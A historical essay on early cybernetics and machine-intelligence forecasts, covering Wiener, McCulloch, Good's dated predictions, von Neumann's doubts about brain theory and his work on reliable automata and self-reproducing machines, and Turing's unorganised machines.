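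The best-known American report was *Time*'s cover story of 23 January 1950, *The Thinking Machine*. *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* describes the cover, which showed one of Aiken's computers as a naval officer above the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?" In this story Wiener came closest to claiming that success was near. *Time* reported his view that wholly automatic factories would come "soon", with artificial brains to order the raw materials, inspect and store them, pay the bills and blow the factory whistle.

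The word "soon" comes from the reporter's paraphrase, so Wiener may have put it differently. In any case, he was talking about what machines would do in factories, which requires no theory of the brain. The reporter also found colleagues who called Wiener a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. Aiken granted that the machines had, in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thought except imagination. He could not define imagination but was sure that no machine was likely to have it.

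McCulloch went further than Wiener and told *Time* that the brain actually is a computer. According to the article, a pulse reaching a synapse may or may not cross it, and "no one knows why". If so, physiologists did not yet understand the basic switch in the computer McCulloch described. Practical computer designers told *Time* that the immediate obstacle was memory, since their vacuum tubes were already a thousand times faster than neurons.

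The reporter ended the *Time* article with its most extravagant passage, wondering in his or her own words whether men's brains would shrink as machines' brains grew, and whether machines would one day rule without seeming to. Two months later, Gerard complained to the Macy group about inflated claims and publicity in magazines such as *Time*.

Wiener came to think that he had said too little about machines. In his 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that automata which the first edition "barely forecast" had since come into their own. An author introducing a new edition has some reason to make such a claim, but Wiener also conceded in the same preface that the body's feedbacks were much more complex than they had once seemed.

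### What people remembered

Stronger evidence of optimism comes from memoirs. In 1951 Jerome Wiesner and Wiener invited McCulloch, Lettvin and the physiologist Pat Wall to join the Research Laboratory of Electronics at MIT. Nearly forty years later, Lettvin wrote that Wiesner had wanted a centre to create a science that was "always in the offing, like a forgotten word on the tip of your tongue".

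This is a good description of feeling close to an answer but poor evidence of a timetable. Lettvin wrote it knowing that the word never came, and he could say "always" only in hindsight. He also says that McCulloch shared the optimism of later AI researchers and felt that "sooner or later" every complex mental process would break down into simple logical steps. McCulloch's belief in that outcome was strong, but Lettvin gives no date for it.

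McCulloch's actions are more telling than Lettvin's description of the mood. He gave up a full professorship of psychiatry in Illinois to become a research associate at MIT and learn formal methods from Wiener. People do not usually make such a move for a subject they expect to fail. This evidence is mixed, though, since Lettvin adds that McCulloch badly wanted to return to New England.

Historians of the period also cite the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who later recalled great confidence at the same laboratory. He was in a position to know, since the programme for MIT's *Conference on Mechanical Translation* (1952) lists him as a research associate there. He was due to speak on 17 June about the needs and possibilities for machine translation, with Wiesner in the chair. But Bar-Hillel, like Lettvin, was remembering a mood, and people can be very confident without agreeing on what they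 expect or by when.

Termini (2006) suggests in *Remarks on the Development of Cybernetics* that the partial results of the first few years made it seem likely that the whole programme would become a scientific theory, and that this expectation explains the movement's early success. This is plausible, since feedback had explained clonus and the logic of nets had produced a theorem. However, Termini quotes nobody from the period who expected such a theory, so his account is a historian's inference about what people thought.

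### Good's dates

In a 1959 report, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if somebody succeeded within the next 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", so he allowed that there might still be no such brain by 2059. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the report.

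Good also predicted that once a machine was capable enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

In 1962 he gave an argument for this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form.
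2. So the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
3. The lizard's handicap is its small brain, so at many times the expense one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby.
4. A small further increase in cost would produce a baby Newton, or better.
5. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.
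6. Science would then develop explosively.

The second step uses the time evolution took to measure how hard the work would be for an engineer. The two may be unrelated, because an engineer has different tools and can copy what already exists. The third step assumes that a baby's brain differs from a lizard's mainly in size. Even if every step is correct, together they don't imply a particular year. Good seems to have known this, since he offered 1978 "for what it is worth". He estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7, plus or minus 1, in dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

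I. J. Good's best-known statement came in 1965, when he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He meant a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is based on talks he gave to a conference at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964.

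Good made his forecast for the end of the century at nearly the same time as his forecast of 1978. The two are compatible, since someone whose best guess is 1978 can easily think an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. By 1970, Muehlhauser reports, Good had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his best guess in 1962.

Good's forecasts failed. "Really useful" is vague enough to argue about, but the explosion he described had not happened by 1989, and nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2004, when his last range ended. His 1965 article opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he may have hoped for an early date as well as expected one. He still deserves some credit for stating ranges and odds, which make it possible to measure how wrong he was.

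Good's numbers are weak evidence of what the founders had expected in the 1940s. He made the first of them six years after the last Macy conference, when AI was already a separate field in which Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were making bold forecasts. He was also predicting what a machine would be able to do. About twenty pages of his 1965 article deal with cell assemblies, groups of neurons that act together, but he wanted these ideas about the brain as a help in designing the machine, and he set no date for knowing whether they were true of real brains.

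J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the edge of the group whose experiments on distorted speech the Macy members had discussed, reported another dated estimate in 1960. A study group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, although he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

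### The group's own cautions

The leaders were most openly cautious about society. Wiener had refused to extend his methods to economics and politics because the runs of data were too short. McCulloch was more hopeful in 1946. He wanted mankind to learn to build a society with enough negative feedback to prevent another, perhaps final, catastrophe, and thought that "we cannot begin too soon". But he asked the social sciences only for long runs of data, which he said would take years to collect. Without that data, nobody could tell whether negative feedback explained the stability of human groups.

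McCulloch gave the plainest caution about the brain at the last Macy conference, in April 1953. He opened his summary of the previous nine meetings by admitting that the members had been very ambitious and judged themselves guilty of "gross ignorance and worse, of theoretical incompetence". He said their most notable agreement was that they had got to know one another a bit better and learned to fight fair.

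McCulloch, the chairman, was partly joking, and he went on to list much that most members accepted. More experiments could remedy the group's ignorance by supplying facts. But as the order of his two charges shows, he thought it worse that, after seven years of meetings, the group did not know how to build the theory it wanted.

In 1946 McCulloch and Pitts explained learning by supposing that connections between neurons grow with use, but McCulloch admitted that he saw no way to prove his account of how success fixes the right connections. By 1953 he could report hints that use changes some junctions, but no evidence that such a change lasts anywhere in the central nervous system. The members had estimated the capacity of human memory at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, a hundredfold range that they regarded as rough agreement, and they could not say where in the brain a given memory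 was. McCulloch said it would be years before they had fully exploited even feedback, their most successful idea.

The man who said this in 1953 probably didn't think a full theory of the brain was close. He may have thought it was close in 1943, when he was claiming that psychology followed rigorously from the physiology of the day. If so, he seems to have changed his mind while the movement was at its most fashionable.

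### Why the record is thin

Little direct evidence survives from 1946 to 1948, because the first five Macy conferences published no transactions. Evidence from those years would be especially useful, since the ideas were new and von Neumann was still attending. A typescript of the first meeting survives among Fremont-Smith's papers at Harvard, but Sugimoto notes that it omits the discussion after Wiener's talk. If anyone asked Wiener how long all this would take, it was probably during that discussion.

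McCulloch admitted that he deliberately gave the floor to whoever disagreed, because this kept the others alert, and that the published transactions show "nary a trace" of those who understood and agreed. A reader who counts the doubts in them will therefore overestimate how doubtful the group was. If most members privately expected quick success, the transactions might not show it.

Memory is an unreliable guide to these dates. Lettvin, who once attended a Macy meeting uninvited and was politely made to leave, remembered that the members spent a week each year between 1947 and 1951 at an inn in Princeton, with Ashby among them. Ashby came only once, in 1952. Even Sugimoto, who corrected Wiener and McCulloch's date for the Princeton meeting, puts the first Macy conference in 1945 instead of 1946.

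Pitts left the least written material. By Lettvin's account, he destroyed all the work he had done under Wiener and wrote almost nothing after about 1958. Wiener's papers are in much better order, and the MIT archive has a file of his correspondence from January to March 1945, the weeks around the Princeton meeting. A file like this could still contain a letter in which one of the founders gives a year for a prediction.

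## Von Neumann's doubts about a theory of the brain

Von Neumann gave the opening talk at the first Macy conference in March 1946. On 29 November he wrote to Wiener that the group had probably chosen the hardest possible subject, the brain, and should study viruses instead. The difficulties of studying the brain had troubled him for most of the year, so he may already have had doubts when he spoke in March.

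Von Neumann had recently been enthusiastic about the logic of neurons. In three lectures on fast computing that he wrote in the second half of 1945, he gave more than twice as much space to "The Logic of Pitts" as to Turing machines, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. He was using this logic to draw circuits for a computer, and it worked well for that purpose, but he came to doubt that it explained anything about brains.

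### The letter to Wiener

Von Neumann had put off writing because he had no alternative to offer. Malapi-Nelson quotes much of the letter, in which von Neumann reasoned like this:

1. The human brain is probably the hardest object anyone could choose to study.
2. Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had proved that some mechanism can do anything one can specify exactly. A result this general holds whatever real brains are like, so nobody can test it against them.
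3. Anyone who wants to know how a real brain works must therefore go back to studying cells, where the complexity is overwhelming.
4. The available methods are far too crude for this. They are like trying to understand ENIAC, the army's giant electronic computer, with a fire hose, or by dropping cobblestones into its circuits.
5. An ant would be no easier. It has fewer neurons, but its body chemistry is harder to reach, its malfunctions are less familiar, and nobody can talk to it.
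6. So the group should start with something much simpler than a nervous system, or even a cell.

Von Neumann thought that the neuron theorems had left matters "rather worse than better than before". This seems exaggerated, since a theorem cannot make the brain harder to study. He may have meant that they had removed the hope of explaining the brain by finding the only kind of mechanism that could think, since McCulloch and Pitts had shown that countless mechanisms could.

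Von Neumann also distrusted the neuron as a starting point. A single cell can be a complete organism that feeds and reproduces, so a theory that treats a neuron as a simple switch leaves out most of the cell's machinery. He compared neurons to the standard parts of an advanced technology, and argued that an outsider could understand the technology better by studying an earlier stage, before such parts existed. This argument is weaker than the others, because an engineer can understand a circuit without knowing the physics of a vacuum tube. The inside of a neuron matters to a theory of the brain only if it changes the signals in ways a simple switch does not.

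Von Neumann suggested studying viruses, and mentioned Delbrück's work on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. He wanted to understand such an organism as one understands a machine from a drawing that shows every nut and bolt. He guessed that a locomotive might have several tens of thousands of parts, so understanding something with that many parts was not beyond human endurance. He also believed, wrongly, that viruses move towards food and use it, which would have made them a simple case of purposeful behaviour. A virus drifts until it meets a host cell, and then uses the cell's machinery.

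Malapi-Nelson reads von Neumann's letter as a rejection of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which studied only inputs and outputs, and argues that von Neumann's doubts helped bring the movement down. The letter's demand for details of the mechanism does fit badly with that paper. But von Neumann consulted Pitts before sending the letter, which suggests that he was trying to redirect the group's work rather than end it.

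Nobody has found a reply from Wiener. The two men probably met in December, but no account of the conversation survives, and Wiener seems never to have mentioned the letter to anyone. If he replied in writing, the reply is most likely in Wiener's *Correspondence, 1946 October-December*, a file that MIT has digitised. Colleagues later noticed a distance between the two friends, though von Neumann's refusal of the MIT post is enough to explain it. The group did invite Delbrück, but he came only once.

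### The Hixon lecture

Von Neumann made his doubts public in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California, on 20 September 1948. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* is the lightly edited text of the lecture. He called McCulloch and Pitts's theorems remarkable, and thought they had settled an old dispute by showing that some mechanism could produce any behaviour that can be described exactly. His tone was friendlier than Malapi-Nelson suggests in calling the lecture a "gloves-off attack" on the two men.

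Von Neumann thought McCulloch and Pitts had left open whether the required net would fit inside a head. Suppose a net has 256 inputs and must fire when an odd number of them are active. The general recipe of 1943 uses a separate neuron for each pattern with an odd number of active inputs, and there are 2²⁵⁵ such patterns, or about 6 × 10⁷⁶. But a tree of 255 copies of the three-neuron net for "A or B but not both" does the same job with only 765 neurons. The theorem guarantees that the enormous net exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find a small one or to decide whether one exists.

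In the discussion, Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase about putting things into words. Von Neumann answered that people might describe all the outward behaviour of the nervous system in 10 or 20 years. They could then draw a fictitious net that did everything on the list, but he suspected that the net would be much larger than the brain, and possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". His estimate of 10 or 20 years was for the description alone, which he argued would not explain the brain.

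Von Neumann asked whether a net could fit into the volume of a human brain and run on the energy that the body supplies, and whether genes could set it up. Unlike the original theorem, these conditions can rule nets out.

Von Neumann also questioned whether anyone could describe all of behaviour in words. He saw no difficulty in describing how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides. One could add triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles suggested only by shading, but as the list grows, it becomes less clear what belongs on it. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape is like another, and he could not tell whether a full account of that ability would take thousands of volumes or millions.

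He then suggested that the simplest description of visual likeness might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. By analogy, the shortest way to describe a thousand random digits is usually to write them all out, whereas a patterned list of the same length can be described in six words, as "a thousand alternating ones and zeros." If vision is more like the random list, a theory of it in ordinary logic would be longer and more confusing than a diagram of the brain.

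The averaging method that Pitts and McCulloch had published the year before counts somewhat against this conjecture, since it is a short rule for recognising a shape wherever it appears. But their rule needs an exact list of the changes that leave a shape the same, and no such list connects a drawn triangle with one suggested by shading. Von Neumann still wanted a new, essentially logical theory and did not conclude that one was impossible. He expected that logic would have to become more like neurology.

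In particular, logic would have to take into account the number of steps. Logicians ask only whether a proof is finite, but the number matters for a machine because it has to finish in time and each operation may go wrong. A long problem might take 10¹² operations, so the chance of an error in each had to be well below one in 10¹². Engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations.

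McCulloch spoke first in the discussion. He envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, while a psychiatrist faces an "alien, or enemy's, machine" and knows only that it gives wrong answers. He said he first needed a theory, even a false one, so that he could ask a question that had an answer. He added that he was only now beginning to need precise anatomical detail. Malapi-Nelson takes this remark as an admission of defeat, but it reads more like a defence, since the theory had given McCulloch a reason to ask anatomists for such detail.

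Other speakers attacked the comparison between brains and machines more directly:

- Lorente de Nó said that he could remember the lecture and that a McCulloch–Pitts net could not, at least not in the way a nervous system does. Von Neumann agreed that nature probably does not build memories out of switching neurons.
- Karl Lashley, a psychologist, thought the talk of precision exaggerated. A person can estimate the books on a shelf at a glance, with some error, and counting them takes much longer. Von Neumann replied that a rough final answer may still need great precision on the way to it, because small errors build up over millions of steps.
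- Paul Weiss, a biologist, pointed out that nervous systems cope with injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Von Neumann answered that armour plate stops any shell below a certain force, however new the gun.

The reply only partly answered Weiss, because armour survives by staying as it is, while an injured animal often finds a new way to do the same thing. Ashby's homeostat, built that same year, came closer to what Weiss had in mind.

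### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

McCulloch remembered that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Von Neumann also used to ask how unreliable parts can produce a reliable result, a problem he took up in five lectures in January 1952, published in 1956.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) assumed that each part errs with a small probability ε at every operation, independently of everything else. Unchecked errors soon destroy a memory. For example, a neuron that excites itself stores a memory by continuing to fire after it is triggered. If ε is 0.01, the chance that it is still in the right state after *s* steps is ½ + ½(0.98)ˢ. After 100 steps this is about 57%, close to chance.

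The obvious remedy is to run three copies of a machine and let one more part pass on the majority's answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting part can also err, which spoils a correct majority or, by luck, corrects a wrong one. The new error is therefore:

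η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each answer goes on to another round of voting, the formula applies again. Starting from an error of 0.1, it gives:

| Rounds of voting | Error if ε = 0.01 | Error if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0374 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.0140 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.337 |

The error settles near 0.0103 with good parts. It cannot fall below 0.01, because the last voting part itself fails that often. If the parts are bad, the error climbs towards ½, where the output is unrelated to the right answer.

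Setting η′ equal to η shows where the boundary lies. Apart from ½, the solutions are:

η = ½ (1 ± √[(1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)])

When ε is below 1/6, the error settles at the smaller solution. If ε is between 1/6 and ½, the number under the square root is negative, so no such level exists and voting cannot make the machine reliable.

In the Hixon discussion, von Neumann had given a more hopeful calculation. A machine that errs once in 10¹⁰ operations makes about 100 errors in a problem of 10¹² operations. Three such machines that compare results after every operation would fail only about once in 33 million problems. But he had ignored errors in the comparison, which the 1952 formula includes.

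Majority voting works well only when all three inputs should agree. In an ordinary network the inputs to a part often carry different messages, so errors build up between votes. Von Neumann proved that one can still control these errors if each part's probability of malfunctioning is below 0.0073, but his construction roughly triples the number of parts for each further step. A calculation of 160 successive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

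His cheaper method replaces every line with a bundle of *N* lines. If at least 93% of them fire, the message is "yes", and if at most 7% fire, it is "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. Each logical operation makes the bundle a little less decided, so a restoring stage follows it, which shuffles the lines and pushes the proportion back towards all or none. This works for ε below 0.0107. For ε = 0.005 he gave these figures:

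| Lines in each bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

Recalculated values in the 2010 edition of the lectures are about three times higher at 20,000 lines, but this hardly matters because a few hundred more lines would make up the difference.

Von Neumann calculated what the method would require in a brain. He assumed 10¹³ working parts, each active ten times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. Each bundle would need 23,000 to 28,000 lines, depending on how he counted the parts. Allowing an error every six months reduced this only slightly. He concluded that about 20,000 lines would be enough in every case that interested him, which was hopeless with vacuum tubes but not absurd with components as small as neurons.

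Von Neumann did not claim that the brain works like his design. He thought the design followed too rigid a plan, and a signal may cross only about ten synapses on its way from a sense organ to a muscle, far fewer steps than a computer takes. He advised taking even plausible explanations of nervous action "with a very large grain of salt". In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. It required them because no bundle, however large, makes the output reliable if a part's error rate, ε, exceeds about one in 93 operations.

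The result does not resolve the question about whiskey either. Voting works because the copies make different mistakes, but whiskey shifts the thresholds of all the neurons together, so the copies may well make the same one. Von Neumann admitted that his assumption of independent errors was unrealistic. His idea of a restoring stage has held up better. Working on the same problem three decades later, Gács (1986) also held that stored information decays unless a machine actively maintains it.

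### Machines that build copies of themselves

Von Neumann had recommended studying viruses partly because they reproduce, and in the second half of the Hixon lecture he treated reproduction as a problem in logic. Organisms make others as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complex ones. Yet one would expect a machine to build only machines simpler than itself, because it seems to need both a complete description of the product and the means to carry out that description.

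He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with a large supply of about a dozen kinds of parts. It has three units:

- A builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- B copies any description.
- C makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and sets it free.

The three together form a machine, D. When someone inserts a description of D into D, it builds another D, copies the description and inserts the copy into the new machine. The result is a complete duplicate, including the description.

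The description covers only D. If it also had to describe itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. The machine avoids this by using the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy.

A description can also include an extra machine, F, which the parent makes along with its offspring. A random change in the description of F alters this by-product but leaves the offspring able to reproduce, while a change in the description of D is usually fatal. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material. He noted that a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete plan.

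Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it for their descendants. Von Neumann's reasoning about reproduction was a great success, but it was the kind of result he had complained of in 1946. It showed how something could reproduce, and it would be just as true if no virus worked that way. He had turned to a simpler subject than the brain, as he had urged Wiener to do, but he had not identified the physical parts of any real organism.

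### *The Computer and the Brain*

Yale invited von Neumann to lecture on the computer and the brain in the spring of 1956. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, illness prevented him from giving the lectures, and his unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, the year after his death.

Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, compared neurons with the electronic parts of the day:

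| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it can respond normally again | About 0.015 seconds | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ seconds |
| Space per part | About 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ |
| Power per part | About 10⁻⁹ watts | 5 to 10 watts for a tube, about 0.1 for a transistor |

Electronic parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, but neurons were 100 million to a billion times smaller and used less power by the same factor. Von Neumann therefore estimated that nervous tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many operations in a given time as electronic parts with the same total volume or power consumption. At the Hixon Symposium, McCulloch had joked that a machine with the ten million tubes needed to match a brain would need Niagara Falls to power it. At 5 to 10 watts a tube, the machine would have used 50 to 100 megawatts, compared with about ten watts for a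 brain.

Von Neumann expected slow, tiny parts to work mostly in parallel and fast, bulky ones mostly in sequence. The two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier ones and a machine that works in sequence has to store its intermediate results. A brain and a computer are therefore likely to do the same task in different ways.

Von Neumann also described the neuron as more complicated than the 1943 model did. Whether a cell fires may depend on which of its synapses are active and where they lie, not just on how many are active. In that case, one should count synapses rather than neurons as the brain's working parts, which makes the number of parts 10 to 100 times larger.

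Von Neumann knew almost nothing about memory, and he compared himself and his contemporaries to the Greeks who had placed the mind in the diaphragm. He estimated memory's capacity at 2.8 × 10²⁰ binary digits, assuming that each of 10¹⁰ neurons takes in 14 digits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever lost. This is hundreds of thousands of times the highest figure the Macy members had accepted. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so it is better to treat it as an upper limit.

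The book's last argument was about the brain's "language". Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, describes how von Neumann worked out that a nervous system would need a precision of perhaps 12 decimal places if it calculated like a computer. He valued this conclusion for its "absolute implausibility", because nerves do not carry numbers that precise. A nerve that signals pressure fires more often as the pressure rises, say between 6 and 60 times a second. Counting its pulses for one second can distinguish only 55 levels, which is less than two decimal places.

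With numbers that rough, errors would swamp a long calculation. The brain must therefore reach its results in far fewer successive steps than a computer takes, and by methods unlike ordinary arithmetic. The final section is titled "The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics".

This is a good argument against the idea that the brain does long calculations the way a digital computer does. It is less conclusive against other exact codes. A brain might use the precise timing of pulses or compare many fibres at once, and von Neumann himself had mentioned relations between the pulses on different lines in 1952.

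Readers still disagree about what von Neumann concluded in *The Computer and the Brain*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his foreword to the third edition, credits the book with defining "the essential equivalence of the human brain and a computer". Peters points out that most of the book lists differences between the two. Kurzweil relies on Turing's universal machine, which could in principle imitate a brain if the brain follows rules. That argument concerns what machines can do, but the text supports Peters on how the brain itself works.

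### Which doubts have held

Von Neumann's complaint about the neuron theorems has held up best. A result that is true of every possible net of neurons cannot show which one is in a person's head, and no later experiment could have changed that.

He also seems to have been right about visual likeness. Machines now recognise faces and handwriting because engineers let large nets adjust their own connections on millions of examples, not because anyone completed a catalogue of shapes. The finished connections are the fullest description anyone has of what such a net has learned. These nets fit inside ordinary computers, however. His fear of a net too large for the universe applied to nets built from a written list of behaviours, and he did not consider how far learning might remove the need for that list.

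One of his doubts was wrong. In 1948 he thought it unlikely that anyone could build machines much more complex than the existing ones without a very advanced theory of automata and information. The largest computers then had about 20,000 switching parts. A single chip can now hold tens of billions, though no one has finished the theory he wanted, in which logic would treat error as physics treats heat. Istrail and Marcus describe his papers on automata as the outline of an unfinished research programme. Engineers managed without the theory largely because transistors became so reliable that few machines need anything like his bundles. Computer scientists do now study how many steps a problem requires, which was part of what he asked for.

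Von Neumann's advice to study bacteriophages turned out well for biology. Delbrück and others used them to help found molecular biology, and researchers have since worked out the complete structure of some viruses in nearly the nuts-and-bolts detail he called for in 1946. He had told Wiener that understanding such an organism might be the greatest step needed. This research explained a great deal about heredity, but it has not led to a theory of the brain.

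## Turing's doubts and Turing's own predictions

From 1947, Turing argued in public that people could build machines that think. He doubted that anyone would do it by copying the brain nerve by nerve or by writing out an adult's abilities as a program, and he expected even a modest success to take about fifty years. Von Neumann's doubts were about a theory of the brain, which also interested Turing, but Turing thought a machine could learn to do what brains do before anyone had explained how brains work.

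### His opinion of the cyberneticians

The best first-hand evidence is an undated letter from Turing to Ashby. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), a collection of Turing's papers, dates it probably to 1946 and certainly to before October 1947. Turing was then designing a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at the National Physical Laboratory. He told Ashby that he cared more about modelling the action of the brain than about practical computing. He expected people to use the ACE at first in a strictly disciplined way, which would leave it uncritical when something went wrong and without originality. But he said it could also try out variations in its behaviour and keep or reject them, as Ashby had proposed.

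In this letter, Turing advised Ashby to simulate Ashby's machine instead of building it. He argued that the ACE, as a practical version of his universal machine, could do the same job, at worst a little more slowly. Even if a brain learns by growing new nerve fibres, the ACE could model the growth by changing its stored data, without any rewiring. Turing therefore agreed with Ashby's main idea but not with his choice of equipment.

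Turing was also an active member of the Ratio Club, travelling from Manchester to attend. Two members proposed him after its first meeting, and one of them had wanted a mathematician to stop the discussions becoming too vague. Husbands and Holland list three talks by him: an introduction to his work in April 1950, "Educating a Digital Computer" in December 1950, and one on the chemical origin of biological form in February 1952.

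Turing's low opinion of McCulloch is hearsay. McCulloch visited him in Manchester in September 1949, a few days after opening the Ratio Club. Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography reports that Turing thought him "a charlatan". Copeland reports the same word from Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, whom he interviewed in 1995, 46 years after the visit. No record survives of what the two men discussed. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, suggest that McCulloch's manner may have been the problem, since his talk had also disappointed the Ratio Club. Bates complained of "purple stuff" that McCulloch had stored up and repeated like a parrot. Even if Gandy remembered correctly, the remark about McCulloch doesn't show that Turing thought networks of neurons were a bad idea, and Turing had designed some himself the year before the visit.

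There is no known surviving comment by Turing on how soon the cyberneticians expected to succeed. Wiener, McCulloch and Pitts had given no date for a theory of the brain, so he may have had no prediction to dispute.

### Why he did not want to copy the brain

Turing explained his objections to copying a human being in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in the summer of 1948. He considered replacing each part of a man with machinery, using television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels, motors and an electronic brain. To learn anything, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where it would endanger the public, and it would still know nothing of food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but much too slow and impracticable.

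Turing also saw little point in copying nerves accurately, and compared it to designing cars that walk on legs. He thought the essential properties of nerves were that they could store information and send it from place to place. Electronic circuits could already do both, and they were far faster.

Turing proposed to start with a brain that had almost no body, and listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable subjects. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement to be feasible. He was wrong about that, as modern language models learned to write fluent English mainly from text.

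The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called the report a "schoolboy's essay". It stayed unpublished until 1968, so few of the cyberneticians can have read it.

Turing also gave a reason to doubt that anyone could explain a brain by watching what it does. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 article in the philosophy journal *Mind*, he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and he doubted that anyone could do it even in a thousand years.

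He used the example to answer people who said that human behaviour follows no laws. The program follows exact laws that an observer would never find, so failing to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. The example is also relevant to the black box that the cyberneticians had discussed at Princeton in 1945. Wiener's white-noise method would reveal nothing about the program, even though the program is far simpler than a brain.

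### Unorganised machines

Most of the 1948 report concerns what Turing called unorganised machines, networks connected largely at random. In the simplest, the A-type, each unit is in state 0 or 1 and takes its inputs from two units picked at random. At every tick of a common clock, each unit multiplies the previous states of its two input units and subtracts the result from 1, so its new state is 0 only if both inputs were 1.

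Turing's example had five units. Unit 1 took its inputs from units 2 and 3, unit 2 from 3 and 5, unit 3 from 4 and 5, unit 4 from 3 and itself, and unit 5 from 2 and itself. From one starting state it went through this sequence:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
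| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The state at moment 6 is the same as at moment 4, so the machine alternates between two states forever. With only 32 possible states, it had to start repeating soon. A network with thousands of units can behave in far more complicated ways, and Turing thought the A-type was about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons.

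To make such a network trainable, he put a small adjustable circuit on every connection and called the result a B-type. In one setting, the circuit turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. In the other, it always outputs 1, which in effect cuts the connection, because a unit with one input stuck at 1 responds only to its other input. A trainer changes these settings until the network does something useful.

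Turing claimed that a large enough B-type could be set to do any required job, and could even act as a universal machine with a limited memory. Copeland points out that this is false of the machine as Turing defined it. A B-type cannot compute "A or B but not both", for which McCulloch and Pitts needed three neurons. Each working connection inverts a signal and the next unit inverts it back, so the network cannot respond to A combined with the absence of B. An easy fix is to have working connections pass signals on unchanged.

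Turing started from random wiring and changed it until the net did what the trainer wanted, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had started from an exact description of what a net should do and worked out the wiring. So his method did not need the complete written description of behaviour that von Neumann thought nobody could supply. His units were also simpler, with no thresholds to set and no special inhibitory connections. Copeland believes Turing was the first to consider building computing machines out of trainable, randomly connected neurons. Turing had read von Neumann's 1945 computer design, which briefly mentions the McCulloch–Pitts paper, but his own report doesn't cite that paper, and Copeland thinks it probably had no influence on him.

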